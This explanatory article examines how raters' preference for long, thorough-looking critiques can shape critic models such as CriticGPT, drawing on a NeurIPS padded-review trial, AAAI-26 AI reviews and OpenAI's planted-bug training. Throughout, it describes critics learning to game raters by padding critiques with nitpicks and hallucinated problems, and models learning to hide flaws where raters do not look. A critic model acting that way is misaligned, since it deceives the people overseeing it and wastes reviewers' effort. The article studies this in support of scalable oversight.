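# Rater preference for long, thorough-looking critiques and its effect on critic models

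## Critic models and how their critiques are rated

A critic model is a language model that takes a question and an answer, usually another model's, and writes a critique that names faults in the answer, most often as several separate comments. Critic models grew out of scalable oversight, which is AI safety research on ways to help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided. Software developers now also use them to review code. A model can also use a critique to write a better version of its answer, called a refinement.

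Developers often train critic models on the scores or rankings that raters give to critiques. A rater may be a person or another language model, usually called a model judge. Either way, the critic learns to write what its raters prefer. If they prefer long critiques that list many issues, whether or not the issues are real and important, training can produce a critic that pads its critiques.

### Why critic models exist

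Much of a chat assistant's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. A rater who overlooks a bug rewards the answer that contains it, and a model trained on enough such mistakes may learn to write answers that look good but have flaws where raters tend not to look. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives this danger as a reason for building critics. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) points out that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) lists misleading information and sycophancy among the things that unreliable feedback can reward.

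*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how a critique can help a rater. A user asks for a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function works out the file's full path and checks whether it starts with "/safedir". A path inside a directory called "/safedir_old" starts with the same characters, so the function opens files there too. A rater in a hurry could easily miss this and approve the function. If a comment points to the faulty line and explains how a similar directory name gets past the check, the rater only has to decide whether that fault is real, rather than search the code for an unknown one.

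Critic models rely on this second job being easier, which Saunders and colleagues, who trained the first critic models of this kind, call a key assumption. They give the example that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. That seems plainly right for the file function, but much less so for a comment about an obscure interaction between two libraries the rater has never used. Padding does harm in cases like the second one.

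### The training loop

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the basic recipe: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. McAleese and colleagues applied much the same recipe to critiques when they built CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code. For a critic, it runs like this:

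1. The critic reads one question and one answer and writes several critiques. Chance enters into how a language model picks its words, so the critiques differ.
2. Raters read the critiques side by side and rank them.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the rankings. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single score, and fitting means adjusting it until it tends to give the higher score to the critique that raters preferred.
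4. The critic writes new critiques, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the critic so that high-scoring kinds of critique become more likely.

Raters evaluate critiques in the second step. In the fourth, the reward model scores many critiques that no rater has read, so it applies any habit the raters had far beyond the critiques they evaluated.

The rankings also record which critique won, but not why. One rater may pick a critique because it found a serious bug, and another may pick a similar one because its eight bullet points looked thorough, but the two choices look alike in the training data. The reward model learns what the winners have in common from many such pairs, and length is about the easiest feature to learn. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training against it is prone to over-optimisation, where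 the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped rising with it.

### Precision and recall

Judging a critique by its claims requires both precision, the share of those claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the answer's real faults that the critique reports.

Suppose an answer has three real faults and a critique makes five claims about it. Two of the claims correctly describe different faults, and the other three describe faults that the answer does not have. The critique's precision is 2/5 and its recall is 2/3. If both correct claims described the same fault, precision would still be 2/5 but recall would be 1/3, so a critic can repeat itself without losing precision.

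The two numbers tend to pull against each other. A cautious critic that names only the one fault it is surest of gets a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. A critic that objects to every line may well catch all three faults, in a critique that is mostly wrong. Researchers who want one figure often use the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

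It comes out low when either number is low. For the critique with five claims it is 1/2.

In practice both numbers are hard to get. Recall requires a full list of the answer's real faults, and for an ordinary answer nobody has one. Researchers make do with a reference bug, which is a fault they know about in advance (often because someone planted it), or with a reference critique that they trust. Precision requires a ruling on every claim, and researchers do not agree on what the ruling should be about:

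- *The Critique of Critique* (2024) splits a critique into small units of information and takes the share that are factual.
- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) takes the share of points that match a reference critique. A correct point that the reference lacks therefore lowers precision.
- Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, who train a model to review scientific papers, count a point only if it is both sound and substantive. A sound point relies on correct premises. A substantive one raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim of the paper, or its central evidence, may not hold.

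The choice of definition can reverse the verdict on a padded critique. If the critique in the example also included five true but trivial remarks, such as noting a dull variable name or a missing explanatory comment, seven of its ten claims would be factual, and factual precision would rise from 2/5 to 7/10. If only sound and substantive points count, precision would fall from 2/5 to 2/10 (taking the two original findings to be substantive). Recall would stay at 2/3 because the added remarks identify nothing new that matters. High factual precision therefore doesn't rule out padding, and any precision figure needs its definition next to it.

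### Nitpicks and hallucinated problems

Those five trivial remarks are nitpicks, complaints that are true or arguable but too minor to be useful. OpenAI defines them as "small complaints that are unhelpful". A hallucinated problem is a fault that the critique reports but the answer does not have. *HalluJudge* (2026) includes an example in which a review comment warns of SQL injection (a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query) on a code change that doesn't involve database queries.

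In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a code-review system they built for a large online service. For every comment, a language model judges separately whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem it raises is fake, and how critical the issue is. Typical nitpicks include requests for excessive code comments and for handling unnecessary edge cases. In their example of a fake problem, the comment asks the programmer to guard against an empty result from a function, but the function belongs to an internal library known to be reliable. The same comment could be a real finding if the library were unreliable, so judging it requires looking at the surrounding code.

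Nitpicks and hallucinated problems also cost the reader different things. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own engineers' code, and write down what they want each of its findings to maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A nitpick that is certainly correct but saves only 1 minute is then worth 1 − 5 = −4 minutes, which is worse than no comment. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct comments on style. A comment about a suspected security hole can be well worth making even if it is as likely to be wrong as right. If it would save two hours when right, it is worth 60 − 5 −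 10 = 45 minutes.

For this reason, a trainer cannot simply tell raters to penalize every false claim. McAleese and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two critiques of the same buggy program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other makes no false claims but raises only two minor quibbles and misses the serious bug. Most programmers would presumably prefer the first.

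### What a rater can see and what a rater must check

A rater comparing two critiques can see immediately that one fills a page and lists nine issues while the other is a paragraph that lists two. To find out how many of the nine are real, the rater has to check each one by reading the answer closely and perhaps running the code or looking up how a library behaves.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a model judge comparing two answers to a question about a picture. The judge can assess helpfulness, depth and level of detail (together called informativeness) from the answers alone, but has to look at the picture to assess accuracy. For critiques, the criticised answer takes the place of the picture, so a rater who never goes back to it can still form a firm opinion about which critique is more thorough.

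According to *ConceptRM* (2026), which deals with automated code review, language models often deliver hallucinated comments in a persuasive and authoritative tone, so junior developers may accept them blindly while senior developers spend significant effort disproving them. Trivial comments add to the checking. McAleese and colleagues expected that their own raters might struggle to validate obscure claims and might also fail to notice an important fault that a critique had left out. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the critique points to them.

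A rater with no time to check critiques can reasonably prefer the one that lists more issues. If two reviewers are equally skilled and honest, the one with the longer list has probably found more real faults. Training may weaken this link between long lists and thorough reviewing. Once long lists earn high scores, a critic can raise its score without finding more faults, because writing down another complaint is easier than discovering another bug.

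### Words, claims and real findings

When raters choose the longer of two critiques, they may be responding to the number of words, the number of claims or the number of real faults it finds. The made-up critiques below all concern the answer with three real faults. Critique A is the earlier example, now with its length stated.

| Critique | Words | Claims | Real findings | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
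| A: the original | 150 | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| B: the claims of A, in more words | 300 | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| C: A plus five false claims | 300 | 10 | 2 | 2/10 | 2/3 |
| D: A plus the third real fault, fully explained | 300 | 6 | 3 | 3/6 | 3/3 |

B, C and D are all twice as long as A, but B and C are padded, meaning that their extra material adds no real and important finding. A rater who prefers D to A is doing the job well, but one who prefers B to A shows length bias, the tendency to score a longer text higher when its content is no better. A preference for C over A is harder to interpret because C has both more words and more claims. Comparing C with B would help, because they are equally long but differ in the number of claims.

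A preference for longer critiques is therefore not proof of bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) makes a similar point about answers in general by splitting their perceived quality into desirability, which covers whatever makes a response reliable and valuable regardless of length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the response and grows with length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) holds that extra length should not change a reward model's reward while correctness stays the same, and in particular should not make the model prefer a wrong response. This standard does not require reward models to ignore length altogether. The experiment behind it uses school mathematics, where a model can expand a correct answer to several hundred words without making it incorrect.

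Critiques are harder to work with. Rewording can lengthen a critique without changing its claims, as in B, but every added claim changes the content, and someone has to check the claim to know whether it improved the critique. An experimenter who counts only words cannot tell the three preferences apart, and one who counts claims without checking them cannot tell C from an equally long list of real faults.

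The trainer wants to reward only the preference for more real findings. A critic rewarded for length would probably make the same points in more words, which wastes the reader's time but doesn't necessarily mislead anyone. Rewarding the number of claims seems more dangerous, because once the critic has listed every real fault, which happens quickly when the answer is good, it can add only nitpicks and hallucinated problems.

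## Human raters score padded reviews higher: a randomized trial

A peer review of a scientific paper is a critique, and people can rate it much as they would rate a critique of an AI answer. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh et al., 2023) reports a randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, that tested whether raters reward padding. The researchers made ten real reviews almost three times as long without adding any new criticism, then showed each rater either the original or the long version. Raters scored the long versions higher, so they were not judging the criticism alone.

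### How ten reviews grew from 268 words to 755

Goldberg and colleagues chose ten papers and picked one review of each at random. The original reviews were roughly 200–300 words long, with a mean of 268. The researchers lengthened them by hand to 600–850 words, with a mean of 755, taking care not to improve them. They added filler by turning the heading of a text box into an opening sentence, repeating the review's summary in later sections, copying in the paper's abstract, or restating the reviewer's multiple-choice answers in prose.

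One of the ten reviews concerned a method for training models that hold up when the data change. The original and long versions of this review list the same three weaknesses and ask the same two questions. The original summarises the paper in three sentences and moves on to its strengths. The long version announces a summary, gives the same three sentences, and then goes through the abstract almost line by line. It says twice that it will discuss strengths and weaknesses, once at the end of the summary and again at the start of the next section. Where the original simply labels a complaint "training efficiency", the long version introduces it as the second con and adds that, in the reviewer's opinion, it regards training efficiency. A new paragraph at the end goes over everything again.

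The 458 raters had all worked on other papers at the conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers. Goldberg and colleagues matched raters to the ten papers by comparing each paper's text with the raters' past work, so the raters should have known the area. None had seen the original review. Each rater received one paper and one version of its review, assigned at random. They knew that the study was about judging review quality, but not that it was about length.

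Raters scored the review's overall quality from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("exceptional"). They also rated, from −2 to 2, how much they agreed that the review showed an adequate understanding of the paper, covered all the required aspects, supported its evaluations well and gave constructive feedback.

### The effect on scores

The long versions got a mean score of 4.29 and the originals 3.73. A 4 on this scale means "good", so the padding raised the average review from just below good to just above it.

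Goldberg and colleagues measure the effect with a statistic they call τ. For each paper, they took every possible pair of scores in which one rater had seen the long version and another had seen the short one. With about 23 raters per version, this gives over 500 pairs per paper. Then, over all ten papers:

τ = (pairs in which the long version scored higher + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

If length makes no difference, the long version wins about as often as it loses, so τ is close to 0.5. If the long version wins every pair, τ is 1. Suppose two raters give the short version of a review 3 and 4, and two others give the long version 4 and 5. The long version wins three of the four pairs and ties the fourth, which counts as half a win, so τ is 3.5/4, or about 0.88.

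In the trial, τ was 0.64. If you picked one rater of each version at random, the long version would have the higher score about 64 times in 100, counting a tie as half a win. To test whether chance could explain this, Goldberg and colleagues shuffled the labels "long" and "short" among the raters of each review 20,000 times. Fewer than one shuffle in 10,000 produced an effect this large.

| Score | τ | 95% confidence interval | Difference in means |
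|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.56 |
| Coverage (5-point scale) | 0.71 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness (5-point scale) | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.37 |
| Substantiation (5-point scale) | 0.59 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.31 |
| Understanding (5-point scale) | 0.57 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.25 |

All of these differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Experience did not clearly reduce the effect. It was somewhat smaller for meta-reviewers than for reviewers (τ of 0.61 against 0.65), but there were only 124 meta-reviewers and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

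Padding raised scores by about half a point on a 7-point scale, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation of estimated review quality. The standard deviation comes from thousands of ordinary ratings that Goldberg and colleagues collected at the same conference. They fitted a simple model in which each score is the sum of the review's quality, the rater's general leniency and leftover noise. In that model, quality has a variance of 0.581, which is a standard deviation of about 0.76 points.

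Under the same model, quality accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores from raters like those in the trial. The rest comes from differences in raters' leniency and from noise. Collecting more ratings tends to average these out, but it doesn't remove a preference for length that most raters share.

The effect was strongest for coverage, and the rating form may explain part of this. Raters had to check that a review commented adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. The filler in the long versions included a sentence giving the reviewer's verdict on all three. This added no information, since both versions already listed those verdicts as scores at the end, but it gave raters a remark to match each item on the form. The form also gave "a short and dismissive review" as an example of very low quality. Raters who favored the long versions were arguably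 following instructions, and anyone who writes a rating form for critiques could introduce the same bias.

The form can't explain everything, though. Scores for substantiation also rose, and the form defined that criterion as correct arguments grounded in the paper's content. The filler didn't add support for any argument, although a copied abstract might make a review look more grounded. Clearer presentation seems unlikely to account for much of the increase, because although one of the long versions splits a dense paragraph of objections into separate steps that are easier to follow, a lot of filler surrounds them.

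### How far the result carries over to critic models

The trial padded reviews only with repetition, keeping the number of claims and the number of false claims fixed. A critic model might instead pad its critiques with nitpicks or hallucinated problems, and it isn't obvious whether raters would reward those more or less than repetition.

False complaints might raise scores more than repetition does, because they are hard to spot without going back to the paper. If experts gave extra credit for visibly empty text, they would probably give at least as much for text that looks like findings. But a rater who catches a false claim has a reason to mark the critique down that repetition doesn't provide. Which effect is larger depends on how much raters check, which the trial did not measure.

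The raters also differed from people who rate critiques for a living. In the journal version of the paper, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025) add that participants were unpaid volunteers. The scores did not affect the reviewers, and the team suggests that raters might put in more effort if the scores did. OpenAI's contractors, who rated critiques for CriticGPT, worked under detailed instructions. Raters might also do better if they knew the material better, but the trial could not use people who had reviewed the same paper, because they had already seen the real reviews.

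Each rater in the trial also scored only one review, whereas critic models usually learn from raters who compare several critiques of the same answer. A rater who saw the original and the long version side by side would soon notice that they made the same points. Comparing critiques therefore protects against pure repetition, but two critiques sampled from a critic model rarely make exactly the same points, so raters would find the padding harder to pick out.

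The trial used only ten reviews, all lengthened in the same style. The confidence intervals allow for chance in who the raters were, but not in which reviews Goldberg and colleagues picked. The trial also compared only two lengths, so we can't tell from it whether a 2,000-word review would have scored higher still or lower.

### Ratings also follow substance

Raters seem to give some weight to real findings as well as length. Goldberg and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which Callaham and colleagues wrote a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws, which served the same purpose as reference bugs in code. They had reviewers assess the manuscript and asked editors to rate the reviews. The editors' ratings correlated somewhat with the number of flaws each reviewer had reported. Length may still have affected the ratings, because a reviewer who reports more flaws will usually write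 more.

Length can also indicate quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite another study, which found that accepted journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations. A further study they cite, from the 2012 computer vision conference CVPR, found a weak positive correlation between a review's length and how helpful the paper's authors thought it was. Goldberg and colleagues note that such a correlation could arise because longer reviews are better or because authors mistake length for quality.

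The same problem affects two more recent figures. *WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) compared several automatic measures of review quality, including word count, with human scores. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the reviews in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On 50 reviews scored for substantiation, meaning how well facts support the claims, word count had a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores. On 509 reviews scored for objectivity, the correlation was 0.33. A well-substantiated review needs room for its evidence, so raters who judged substantiation perfectly could still produce a correlation of 0.77.

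Still, word count was surprisingly hard to beat. On the 50 reviews, the share of claims that came with evidence correlated with human scores at only 0.45. The measure that Mori and colleagues propose reached 0.82. It multiplies the number of words in the review by a language model's average rating of how plausibly the evidence supports each claim. When they replaced the model's ratings with random numbers, the typical correlation was still 0.79. On the 509 reviews, word count correlated better with human scores than the proposed measure did, and only a model trained directly on human objectivity scores beat word count, at 0.49.

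Mori and colleagues also built a larger set of lengthened reviews, inspired by the NeurIPS trial. They had a language model summarise each of 1,000 reviews from another machine-learning conference, then added each summary to its original, which raised the mean length from 337 to 572 words. No people rated these reviews, so they cannot confirm or refute the trial, but they show how repetition affects automatic measures. The share of claims with evidence rose only from 0.45 to 0.47. When Mori and colleagues multiplied that share by word count, as an earlier measure does, the average rose from 163 to 285, so a developer who scored critiques that way would reward repetition.

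Unexpectedly, the model trained on human objectivity scores gave the longer versions lower scores than the originals, 1.05 on average against 1.68. This is weak evidence against the idea that a human preference for length always passes into a model trained on human scores. The model may not be good at recognising quality, since it gave slightly higher scores to reviews that a model judge had labelled deficient than to those labelled sufficient. The machine-written summary added to the end of each longer version may also have been unlike anything in its training data.

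### Why raters might reward length

The most obvious explanation is that checking a review takes work. Chaiken (1980) distinguishes between judging a persuasive message systematically, by working to understand its arguments and decide whether they are valid, and judging it heuristically, by relying on simple rules. People are more likely to rely on simple rules when the issue matters little to them. Similarly, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) found that the quality of the arguments did most to change people's minds when an issue affected them personally, while the expertise of the source mattered most when it didn't.

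Length can serve as such a rule. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people may learn that length implies strength if the strong messages they encounter tend to be longer. They cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which readers who seemed to be relying on simple rules agreed more with a message that contained nine arguments than with one that contained three. Unlike the NeurIPS trial, that experiment varied the number of arguments and not just the number of words.

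Careful readers seem to react differently. According to a Japanese-language summary of the 1984 experiment, participants read a case for introducing a graduation exam. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected how persuasive they found the case, but the quality didn't. When it was to start the following year, quality mattered, and adding more weak arguments made the case less persuasive. If raters of critiques behaved like the second group, adding nitpicks would lower a critic's score.

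Wood and colleagues tested the effect of wordiness alone, with a design that resembles the NeurIPS trial. They gave 120 students a message with three arguments against environmental preservation. The arguments were either strong or weak, and each was either short or about twice as long with essentially the same information. To measure how much each student could recall about preservation, they had asked the students a week or two earlier to list their beliefs about it and what they had done about it.

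The students who had listed the least changed their opinions more after reading the long message. For everyone else, length made no detectable difference, and those who had listed the most responded to the strength of the arguments. This fits the idea that people rely on length when they can't judge the content. The evidence is limited, though, because the overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not statistically significant. On average, students thought the writer of the long message was more expert, but they did not rate the message itself as more valid.

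This explanation only partly fits the NeurIPS trial. The raters were experts in roughly the right field and had the paper in front of them, so length should not have swayed them, just as it did not sway the knowledgeable students. Yet they scored the padded reviews higher. They may have known the field but not the paper, or they may have lacked a reason to make the effort, as unpaid volunteers with nothing at stake. A developer would want raters who know the particular answer well if the problem was knowledge, and better incentives or more time if it was effort. The trial doesn't show which it was, because Goldberg and colleagues didn't vary how much the raters knew or cared.

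### How people rated AI-written reviews

More recent evidence comes from AI-written reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one AI review and at least two human ones. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for different kinds of problem in separate stages, then to criticise and revise its own draft. Everyone could see which review came from the AI.

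Authors and committee members then filled in 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review, with answers from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.48 points higher than the human ones for thoroughness and 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to make technical errors (by 0.22). Even so, 53.9% called the AI reviews useful, against 20.2% who did not.

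The written comments follow the same pattern. Biswas and colleagues had a language model sort 320 of them into themes. Breadth and thoroughness were among the most common forms of praise, while nitpicking and excessive length were among the most common complaints. One mostly enthusiastic author said the review tended towards exhaustive checklists and did not always identify which issues mattered most.

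Length alone does not explain the thoroughness score. To see what the system could detect, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. The full system caught 64% of them, while a single prompt to the model caught 43%. This test measured recall but not precision, because nobody counted the false complaints in the same reviews. It also did not compare the system with human reviewers.

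The survey has other weaknesses as evidence about padding. Respondents chose whether to take part, they knew which reviews came from an AI, and nobody held length constant. Authors filled in 2,500 of the 3,825 questionnaires about human reviews but only 575 of the 2,009 about AI reviews, so the overall comparison is partly between authors' ratings and committee members' ratings. Goldberg and colleagues found that even among reviews of similar length that outsiders rated about equally, authors scored those recommending acceptance 1.41 points higher on the 7-point scale than those recommending rejection. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 made no recommendation, so authors may have resented them less.

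The complaints about length are harder to reconcile with the NeurIPS trial, in which people gave longer reviews higher scores. Part of the reason may be that the AI reviews were longer than any the trial tested. The readers also had different tasks. Raters in the trial only had to score a review, and the filler added at most a few minutes of reading. Authors at AAAI-26 had to work out which points needed an answer, and committee members had to weigh those points before making a decision. Critic models normally learn from raters who only score critiques, while the people who use the critiques have to act on them.

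## What CriticGPT's raters rewarded

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on ratings from paid contractors, who were told to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques without nitpicks. The raters in the NeurIPS trial were unpaid, and their form arguably nudged them towards longer reviews. If padding still appeals to raters given OpenAI's instructions, telling raters to value brevity won't be enough to stop it.

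Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by people, even though CriticGPT's contained many more nitpicks and hallucinated problems. They also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, which contained more of both. These preferences make sense if the contractors cared mainly about whether a critique found the bugs. But a critique that finds more bugs usually needs more words, and McAleese and colleagues did not test how much of the preference came from length alone.

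### The rating form

Contractors saw four critiques of the same piece of code side by side, with no label showing who or what had written each one. They rated every critique from 1 to 7 on six questions:

| Question | 1 means | 7 means |
|---|---|---|
| Does it point out the reference bug? | definitely missed | definitely included |
| Does it miss any clear and severe problems? | missing problems | all problems mentioned |
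| Does it have at least one nitpick? | no | yes |
| Does it have at least one fake problem? | no | yes |
| How concise is it? | very wordy | very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | the worst critique | the best critique |

On the form, "fake problem" meant a hallucinated problem. A 4 on any of the first five questions meant that the contractor was unsure. A 7 for nitpicks therefore means that the contractor was certain there was at least one, so a critique with one obvious nitpick should get the same score as a critique with six. Contractors also had to explain their ratings in writing, and a more experienced colleague reviewed a random sample of their work, which was 14% of tasks for the median contractor.

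McAleese and colleagues had raters compare critiques side by side because people rate more consistently within a set than across sets. But if all four critiques in a set are padded, the least bad one can still get the top score.

Only the last question was used directly in training. The reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, so a nitpick counted against a critique only if the contractor let it affect the overall score. Looking for nitpicks and fake problems first probably made contractors more careful than people who simply pick a favourite, but they still had to decide for themselves how many nitpicks to accept in a critique that caught a serious bug. Saunders and colleagues had used a simpler safeguard in 2022, asking raters to mark whether each critique was "clearly and unambiguously helpful".

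### Why OpenAI planted bugs

For more than half of the training data, contractors first planted bugs in the code, which McAleese and colleagues call tampering. It went roughly like this:

1. A contractor edited an answer from ChatGPT to introduce a subtle bug, or several.
2. The contractor described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. These descriptions formed a "gold critique".
3. The contractor ran an existing critic model on the code, to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler because of it.
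4. The same contractor rated the gold critique alongside three critiques from models.

Tampering gave the contractors reference bugs. Someone who has just planted a bug already knows what is wrong with the code, so they can tell almost at once whether a critique found it. Tampering also supplied a lot of buggy code. Many ordinary ChatGPT answers have no severe fault, so critiques of them teach a critic little about finding one. McAleese and colleagues also worried that style affects which critique people prefer, so preference rates on ordinary answers might make a critic look better than it is.

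The reference bug helps mainly with checking recall, though, because the contractor can see whether the critique catches that particular fault. It helps much less with precision, because the contractor still has to check every other claim. ChatGPT's original code may have had bugs of its own, so a contractor can't dismiss a claim just because it concerns something other than the reference bug. Unlike most raters, a contractor who has edited the code will at least know it fairly well.

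Planting bugs in the training code seems to have made the critics better at finding bugs. McAleese and colleagues trained other critics only on comparisons about unmodified code, and those critics did far worse at finding both planted and natural bugs in a test where GPT-4 stood in for the human raters. They suspect that the reward model caused the difference. Contractors agreed less about which critique was better when they had no reference bug, so the reward model had less consistent rankings to learn from.

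### The gold critiques were short

The gold critiques were much shorter than the ones that models wrote. McAleese and colleagues give average lengths for the training data in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes (an English word is usually one or two tokens):

| Mean length in tokens | Unmodified code | Tampered code |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer | 313 | 396 |
| Model critique | 226 | 310 |
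| Gold critique | none | 126 |

On tampered code, the average gold critique was about 40% as long as the average model critique. Model critiques were longer for tampered code than for unmodified code, but the tampered answers were also longer, so the planted bugs may explain little of the difference. The data come from several months of work with many versions of the critic, so the averages don't describe any single model.

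Dividing the totals in the same table by the means gives roughly 7,300 tampered answers, each with three model critiques and one gold critique, and 5,700 unmodified answers, each with four model critiques. By this estimate, about 56% of the answers were tampered with, less than the "large majority" mentioned in the paper's text.

Contractors tended to rate their own gold critiques higher than independent raters did. Hiding the source can't have helped much, since people recognise what they wrote a little earlier. Contractors only occasionally called a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own. So in thousands of training comparisons, a short critique that described the planted bug probably ranked at or near the top, ahead of longer critiques by models.

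This may have protected CriticGPT from length bias by accident. The rankings used to train the reward model would have included many cases in which the brief critique won, even if contractors preferred longer critiques when they compared the model-written ones with each other. McAleese and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and they didn't train a critic without the gold critiques to test it. If it is right, a developer who used the same rating form without the gold critiques might get a wordier critic.

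### Three comparisons on natural bugs

OpenAI had contractors write critiques to compare with CriticGPT's. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then rated the critiques.

McAleese and colleagues ran two kinds of test. One used planted bugs, as in most of the training data, and the other used natural bugs from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. In both tests the raters saw a description of the known bug.

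On the planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The margins were smaller on the natural bugs:

| Comparison on natural bugs | Preference for the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| People helped by CriticGPT against people alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

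A 69% interval is about half as wide as the usual 95% interval. Even at twice the width, none of these intervals would include 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones despite a much higher rate of nitpicks and hallucinated problems, but CriticGPT also found more bugs. McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques to see why people had caught fewer. The first reason they list is that people made fewer comments, followed by gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. So the human critiques missed more bugs and also looked less thorough, and a rater would have preferred CriticGPT whether they carefully checked for missed bugs or just liked longer lists.

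The comparison with ChatGPT is better evidence that the raters weren't just counting comments. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's, which contained more nitpicks and hallucinated problems, and OpenAI attributes the preference "in part" to this difference. ChatGPT also tended to make more comments, so a simple preference for longer lists should have favoured it. But CriticGPT's critiques were more comprehensive here too, so a rater who ignored nitpicks could still have preferred them. The preference rate doesn't measure how much the nitpicks mattered.

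The middle row of the table covers critiques that contractors made by editing CriticGPT's. The contractors often deleted some of its comments, and less often added their own. The edited critiques had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than CriticGPT's own and were about as comprehensive. But they beat unaided human critiques only 60.4% of the time, against 62.8% for CriticGPT's. This suggests that raters may not have minded nitpicks much.

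That is weak evidence, because the gap could easily be chance and nobody reports a direct comparison between the edited critiques and CriticGPT's. Removing nitpicks could have a modest benefit that these comparisons were too noisy to detect. Still, the more comprehensive side won all three comparisons, and the side with fewer nitpicks won only one. The contractors seem to have put recall first, and they may well have been right to, since every answer in these tests contained a known bug and a critique that misses a serious bug isn't much use, however concise it is.

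### Why a longer list catches more bugs

McAleese and colleagues noticed throughout the project that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. Models that hallucinated more often also caught more of the known bugs. The researchers didn't find this surprising, because a longer list of claims is more likely to include any particular problem, and also more likely to include a nitpick.

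To illustrate how strong the effect can be, suppose each claim has a 20% chance of identifying the reference bug and a 30% chance of being a nitpick, independently of the other claims. A critique with n claims then finds the bug with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ and contains at least one nitpick with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ.

| Claims | Chance of finding the bug | Chance of at least one nitpick | Expected number of nitpicks |
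|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 51% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 67% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 97% | 3 |

Suppose one critic makes ten claims, another makes two, and each claim is equally likely to be right. The first critic is no more skilled, but it has more chances to find the bug. A rater who sensibly prefers whichever critique found the bug will therefore reward the longer list most of the time, even without any bias toward length.

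The penalty for nitpicks doesn't grow as fast as the number of claims. Going from five claims to ten doubles the expected number of nitpicks but raises the chance of at least one only from 83% to 97%. OpenAI's contractors were asked whether a critique contained at least one nitpick, so a second or third would hardly affect their answer. The question about fake problems has the same weakness. This is an inference from the wording of the form, and contractors could still penalize extra nitpicks when rating conciseness or overall quality. But the published nitpick rates seem to come from this question too. If so, a critique with four nitpicks counts the same as a critique with one, and the true gap between CriticGPT and people could be larger than those rates suggest.

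CriticGPT's full critique of the "/safedir" function illustrates the problem. The first comment identifies the real flaw. The second says that the function opens files only for reading, and the third says that printing an error message could reveal sensitive details. The critique ends by saying that the issues must be addressed. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the model overstates how serious the other issues are. A contractor would presumably give this critique a 7 for the reference bug and, if both other comments count as nitpicks, a 7 for nitpicks. Deleting one of those two comments would improve the critique but leave both scores unchanged.

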